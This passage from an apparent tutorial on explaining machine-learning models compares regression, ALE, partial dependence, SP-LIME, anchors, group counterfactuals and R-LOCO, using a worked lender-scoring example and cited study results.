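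A feature can go with higher outputs even if the model never uses it. Suppose the lender's files contain a third feature, w, which equals v plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The formula for f stays the same, so w has no effect on the output. If the auditor's file includes u and w but not v, the regression gives w a slope of 1.97, almost the same as v's. The correlation between w and the output is 0.47.

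LIME samples w separately from v. Since changing w alone never changes the output, LIME gives it a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. Both results are correct, because applicants with more w do get higher outputs and the model does ignore w. Amoukou and Brunel mention this as a well-known choice between being "true to the data" and being true to the model.

The regression supports predictions about other applicants from the same population. It also shows unequal outcomes, which matter to an auditor concerned with fairness. A lender that never looks at postcodes may still approve more people from rich areas. LIME's zero instead supports the conclusion that editing only w in a file won't change the decision.

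Neither result shows what causes what in the world. An applicant who raises their v might also change their w and u, and the model contains no information about that. They also don't show whether a higher v makes people more likely to repay their loans, because f is the lender's score, not actual repayment.

If the file includes both v and w, the regression would give w a slope of zero with unlimited data. But v and w are so similar that the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 3 points for 100 applicants and still 0.3 for ten thousand. Someone who can query the model could change w for a few applicants and see that the output doesn't change.

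### Curves for one feature at a time

A regression coefficient reduces a feature's effect to one number, so it can't show that increasing the feature helps up to a point and then hurts. Several methods draw a curve instead. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) compares three of them.

A marginal plot shows the average output for people who have a given value of u. A partial dependence plot shows the average output when everyone in the data is assigned that value of u and their other features stay the same. For the lender, both plots give the curve 4.5u − u², which peaks at u = 2.25.

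The two curves differ when features are correlated. Suppose the lender had a second population in which v closely follows the line v = (u − 1)/2, so that v rises from about 0 to about 1.5 as u rises from 1 to 4. The marginal plot then includes the effect of that rise in v. Apley compares this to omitted-variable bias, the error when a regression leaves out a relevant feature.

Partial dependence avoids this bias, but it queries the model on applicants who don't exist, such as one with a u of 5 and a v of −1. A flexible model such as a regression tree can't be trusted to extrapolate to such cases, and Apley shows that this can make the curve unreliable. The curve still correctly describes f, since it uses outputs the model would return, but it is a poor guide to how the model treats actual applicants.

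Apley's alternative is accumulated local effects, or ALE. For u, the procedure is:

1. Divide the observed range of u into intervals. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which applies ALE to a model of survival times, uses 20 intervals with boundaries at quantiles of the data.
2. For each person in an interval, query the model with u at the upper edge and again at the lower edge, leaving the person's other features unchanged, and subtract.
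3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

ALE stays close to real cases because it moves each person only within their own interval. It averages differences rather than outputs, so it doesn't attribute the effect of v to u. It also needs only 20,000 queries for 10,000 applicants, while a partial dependence plot with 20 points needs 200,000.

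The table shows how much each curve changes between u = 1 and u = 4 for the lender's unchanged model:

| | u and v independent | v follows u |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal plot | −1.5 | +3 |
| Partial dependence | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| ALE | −1.5 | −0.75 |

In the second population, all three figures are correct, but each measures something different. People with a u of 4 get 3 points more than people with a u of 1. If v kept its average value for everyone, the higher u would subtract 1.5 points. If v took the values that people at each level of u actually have, the higher u would subtract 0.75 points.

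Single-number measures of a feature's importance can disagree in the same way. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that when features are highly correlated, measures that vary one feature independently of the others often give very different results from measures that account for the correlation.

To compare a with b, we can read both features' ALE curves in the original population. The change in u contributes −1.5 and the change in v contributes +2, for a total of +0.5. The actual difference is 1, and the remaining 0.5 comes from the interaction of u and v. Apley also defines second-order effects for pairs of features. Here the second-order effect is (u − 2)(v − 0.5), which is 0.5 higher at b than at a. Adding it gives the correct difference, but ALE assigns this 0.5 to the pair and doesn't divide it between u and v. With more features there may also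 be higher-order effects, which Apley doesn't expect people to plot often because they are hard to interpret.

A curve also averages over people whom the feature affects differently. The lender's curve for v is a straight line with a slope of 2, but one more unit of v adds 5 points for an applicant with a u of 5 and subtracts 1 for an applicant with a u of −1. Individual conditional expectation plots, which Apley cites, avoid this by drawing a separate curve for each person. These plots quickly become crowded, and the reader has to find the patterns by eye.

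### Choosing local explanations instead of averaging them

Averaging the local explanations for every applicant can hide a strong effect, because positive and negative slopes cancel. The slopes of u at a and b are +2 and −3, which average −0.5, so u appears to have a slight negative effect even though it strongly affects both applicants. The same thing happens across the whole population. The slope of u is positive for 54 percent of applicants and negative for the rest, and its average is only 0.5, although its average size, ignoring the sign, is 3.1. For v, the average slope is 2 and the average size is 2.2. Judged by average slope, v therefore looks four times as important as u, even though u has the larger average size.

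Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing people a small selection of LIME explanations instead. Their method, SP-LIME (submodular pick), works as follows:

1. Run LIME on every input in the dataset.
2. Record the absolute size of each feature's coefficient in each explanation.
3. Give each feature an importance score that grows with the sum of these sizes.
4. Pick explanations one at a time. At each step, choose the one that adds the most importance from features not yet shown, until the user's limit is reached.

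Finding the best selection is computationally hard, but Ribeiro and colleagues note that this step-by-step choice always achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible total.

The absolute values prevent cancellation, but they also mean that SP-LIME ignores signs when it chooses which explanations to show. If it picks a's explanation first, it has covered both u and v. Adding b's explanation then doesn't increase the coverage score, even though its slope for u has the opposite sign. SP-LIME selects explanations that involve different features, whether or not they cover different parts of the input space.

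It also takes a lot of computation because, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, it needs a LIME explanation for every observation. With LIME's default of 5,000 samples per explanation, the auditor's ten thousand files would require 50 million queries. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the result is only a small sample of the model's global behaviour, and that showing more explanations makes the model harder to understand.

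The selection did help people choose between two models. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people without machine-learning expertise to compare two classifiers of posts about atheism and Christianity, one trained on the original newsgroup posts and the other on a version without many of the words that don't generalise. The first classifier was more accurate on held-out posts, at 94 percent against 89, but less accurate on a new set of web pages, at 57 percent against 69. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* reports that 75 percent of participants identified the classifier that did better on the web pages when they saw randomly chosen LIME explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues report that SP-LIME improved on this considerably. A few bad explanations are enough to discredit a model without showing why it gave two particular posts different labels.

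### Rules that state whom they cover

An anchor, a rule under which the model's decision almost always stays the same, states which inputs it covers, such as all reviews that contain "not" and "bad". Ribeiro and colleagues measure an anchor in two ways:

- Precision is the share of altered inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the explained input.
- Coverage is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy the rule.

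The method looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those with a precision of at least 95 percent. The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time. At each step, it estimates the precision of the candidate rules by querying the model, and uses most of the queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. For tables, it copies all the features that aren't in the rule from a single real row, which preserves the correlations among them.

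One model of loan outcomes, for example, predicted a bad loan when the applicant's credit score was 649 or less, whatever the other features. For scores between 649 and 699, the rule also needed a condition on the size of the loan. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that such rules explain the model on only part of the input space.

Anchors may also fail to find any rule. The Alan Turing Institute lists this among the method's limitations, along with its need for many samples and its reliance on dividing numerical features into ranges. These ranges can cause the failure, as with the lender's applicant a. If rules may use only the quartiles of u and v as cut points, the best rule that includes a has a precision of 87 percent, which is too low for an anchor.

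With free choice of cut points, both applicants have perfectly precise rules:

| Applicant | Rule | Decision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | u at most 1 and v at most 0.5 | Rejected | 17% |
| b | u from 0.9 to 4 and v at least 0.9 | Approved | 19% |

These rules help us compare a and b. Applicant a meets b's condition on u and fails only the condition on v. If a had the same value of v as b, it would satisfy the whole rule and be approved, so the difference in v is enough to explain the different decisions. The same reasoning works for any pair in which one input fails only some of the other's conditions, though a rule with 95 percent precision has exceptions, and the altered input could be one of them.

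But the conclusion depends on which rule the search returns. The rule "u from 3 to 4 and v at least 0.9" is also perfectly precise for b, and a fails both conditions. Someone who saw only that rule might conclude that a's low u was part of the reason the outputs differ. Preferring rules with wide coverage makes this mistake less likely, because they have fewer unnecessary restrictions.

### Counterfactuals for groups

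A counterfactual can also describe a group, by giving a change that would reverse the decision for many people. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduces AReS (Actionable Recourse Summaries), a method meant to help decision makers check a model before deployment, for example for differences in the changes men and women would need to make. AReS produces two-level rules. The outer level defines a subgroup, such as men, and the inner level gives changes for people within it, such as "if no job and no property, then job and property".

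AReS searches for a small set of short rules that apply to as many rejected people as possible, reverse their rejections and are easy to follow. It estimates how hard each feature is to change from experts' comparisons of two features at a time, because Rawal and Lakkaraju expect experts to find this easier than putting a number on the difficulty.

A single change that works for everyone in a group has to be large enough for the person furthest from approval, which may be more than the others need. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) therefore fixes only the direction of the change and lets its size vary. The method tries many random directions, keeps the one that would reverse the most decisions for a change of a set size, and then finds the smallest step in that direction that works for each person.

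Raising v within the population's range could get 56 percent of the lender's rejected applicants approved. An increase of 0.5 would be enough for a, but a fixed increase would have to be 3 units to work for everyone in this group. Offering a second direction, raising u instead, brings the total to 89 percent. The remaining applicants are low in both features and have to raise both.

Ley and colleagues compared GLOBE-CE with AReS and with a faster version of AReS that they wrote themselves. The table shows the results for neural networks, with coverage meaning the share of rejected inputs whose decision changed:

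| Dataset | AReS: coverage, time | Fast AReS: coverage, time | GLOBE-CE, one direction: coverage, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 51%, 101 s | 64%, 32 s | 66%, 7 s |
| German Credit | 73%, 2,712 s | 72%, 13 s | 85%, 2 s |
| Default Credit | 7%, 7,984 s | 99.8%, 37 s | 98.5%, 4 s |
| HELOC (credit risk) | 5%, 9,999 s | 52%, 109 s | 93%, 5 s |

On Default Credit, Fast AReS covered slightly more people than GLOBE-CE, but its changes were on average more than three times as large by the cost measure. Fast AReS also had higher coverage in a few cases with two other types of model. The cost measure is rough, since Ley and colleagues count a step between neighbouring tenths of any feature's range as one unit, however hard that step is in practice.

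They also asked people with a background in machine learning to look for bias in two models, and analysed 16 of the 24 responses. The first model was biased against women, but rejected men needed larger changes to get approved. Seven of the eight people using AReS reported a bias in the changes required, but none described it correctly, while seven of the eight using GLOBE-CE described it correctly. On the second model, four described the bias correctly with GLOBE-CE and none with AReS. The groups are very small, but a plausible explanation for the first result is that GLOBE-CE showed how many people each rule applied to, which participants needed to know to work out the average size of the changes required.

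A shared direction lets us compare two rejected applicants, which separate counterfactuals don't. Applicant a must move by 0.5v to be approved, and a rejected applicant at (4, 0) must move by 0.875v, so a is closer to approval in that direction. But the method covers only rejected applicants, so it can't explain how a differs from b.

### Regions in which the model behaves alike

Fitting one plane to the lender's whole population explains little because u helps some applicants and hurts others. If we split the population at u = 2 and fit a separate plane to each half, the fit improves greatly:

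| Region | Slope of u | Slope of v | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 2 | 28% |
| u below 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 90% |
| u above 2 | −2.5 | 3.5 | 93% |

The two planes predict outputs of 2.75 for a and 3.25 for b, a difference of half a point. They don't show how much of that difference comes from u and how much from v, because a and b are in different regions and neither region's slopes apply all the way from a to b.

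We could choose the boundary because we know the formula. Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out Covariates), tries to find such regions from data. They propose it to address a problem they identify in LIME and in SHAP values (which they call local Shapley values). Their main example is a model with six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. If the sixth is zero or less, the output is x₁ + x₂. Otherwise, it is x₃ + x₄.

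For a person whose sixth feature is negative, the model doesn't use x₃, so changing it has no effect. But SHAP reveals the features in every possible order, and in half of these orders x₃ comes before x₆. In those orders, x₆ still has a one-half chance of being positive when x₃ is revealed, so revealing x₃ changes the expected output by x₃/2. In the other orders it contributes nothing, so its average credit is x₃/4. By the same calculation, x₁ gets 3x₁/4 instead of the full x₁.

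LIME has a similar problem because its samples include people with a positive sixth feature. Amoukou and Brunel also found that halving the kernel width on a credit dataset changed the sign of 20 percent of LIME's coefficients.

The credit SHAP gives x₃ would mislead someone who wants to know which features affected this person's output. Some credit is reasonable if the question is about the population, because SHAP compares this person with a population in which x₃ matters for half the people.

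R-LOCO goes through four steps:

1. Train one model to predict the outputs from all the features, and further models that each leave out one feature.
2. For each person, record how much the prediction error grows when each feature is missing.
3. Group people for whom these increases are similar.
4. Average the increases within each group, and give everyone in it the averages as their explanation.

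The method needs only a file of inputs and outputs, so an auditor who can't query the model can use it. It places a new person in the group whose members are nearest to them in the input space.

Amoukou and Brunel tested the method on three artificial models made of pieces, where they knew which features mattered for each input. The table shows the share of these features that each method ranked at the top, averaged over 50 runs. LOCO is the same leave-one-out measure averaged over the whole population.

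| Method | Linear pieces | Curved pieces | Pieces with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Local Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

LIME and local Shapley values did about as well as a method that gives every input the same explanation. In the linear test, even picking two of the five eligible features at random would find 40 percent of the right ones on average. However, all three models switch abruptly between pieces, which is the kind of structure R-LOCO is designed to detect. The scoring also did not account for whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

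Amoukou and Brunel also tested real data by setting the features that each method ranked highest to zero and measuring how much the model's error grew. R-LOCO did best on a diabetes dataset. On California house prices, it did best for the top three features, but another regional method did slightly better beyond those. R-LOCO explains new cases almost instantly once it is trained. But its total running time on the house prices, including training, was 34 seconds, about the same as LIME's 35 and longer than SHAP's 21.

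The method can fail to separate regions in which a feature has opposite effects. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a model that returns x₂ if x₁ is positive and −x₂ if it is negative. Leaving out either feature increases the squared error by x₂² in both regions, so they look identical. They suggest also recording whether the prediction without the feature was too high or too low, which fixes this example.

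The suggested addition doesn't fix the lender's case. Applicants at (1, 0.5) and (3.5, 0.5) both get an output of 3.5. The best prediction for either is 2 without u and 3.5 without v, so their importance scores are identical even with the addition. But one more unit of u would have opposite effects on them, since the slopes are +2.5 and −2.5. R-LOCO would have no basis for putting them in different groups.

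The method can't explain a difference between two people in the same group, because it gives them the same explanation. If they are in different groups, it gives two lists of importance scores. These show that the model relies on different features for each person, but they don't show what produced the gap between their outputs.

### Differences between whole datasets

Comparing two datasets is a separate task, because their outputs may differ even if the model stays the same. If next year's applicants had the same u as this year's but one more unit of v each, the lender's average output would rise from 2 to 4 without any change to f, and an auditor who looked only for changes in the model would not find the cause.

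Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is different between these datasets?*, argue that methods such as LIME and counterfactual explanations can't explain how two datasets differ, because they all explain a model. They offer tools that explain the differences directly. One tool takes two labelled datasets in which different features are important for predicting the label, and looks for the examples in one dataset whose removal would make the importance of the features as similar as possible in both. A person can then examine those examples to see what they have in common. To avoid relying on a single model, Babbar and colleagues average each feature's importance over all the decision trees that predict nearly as well as the best one, and repeat this on resampled versions of the data.
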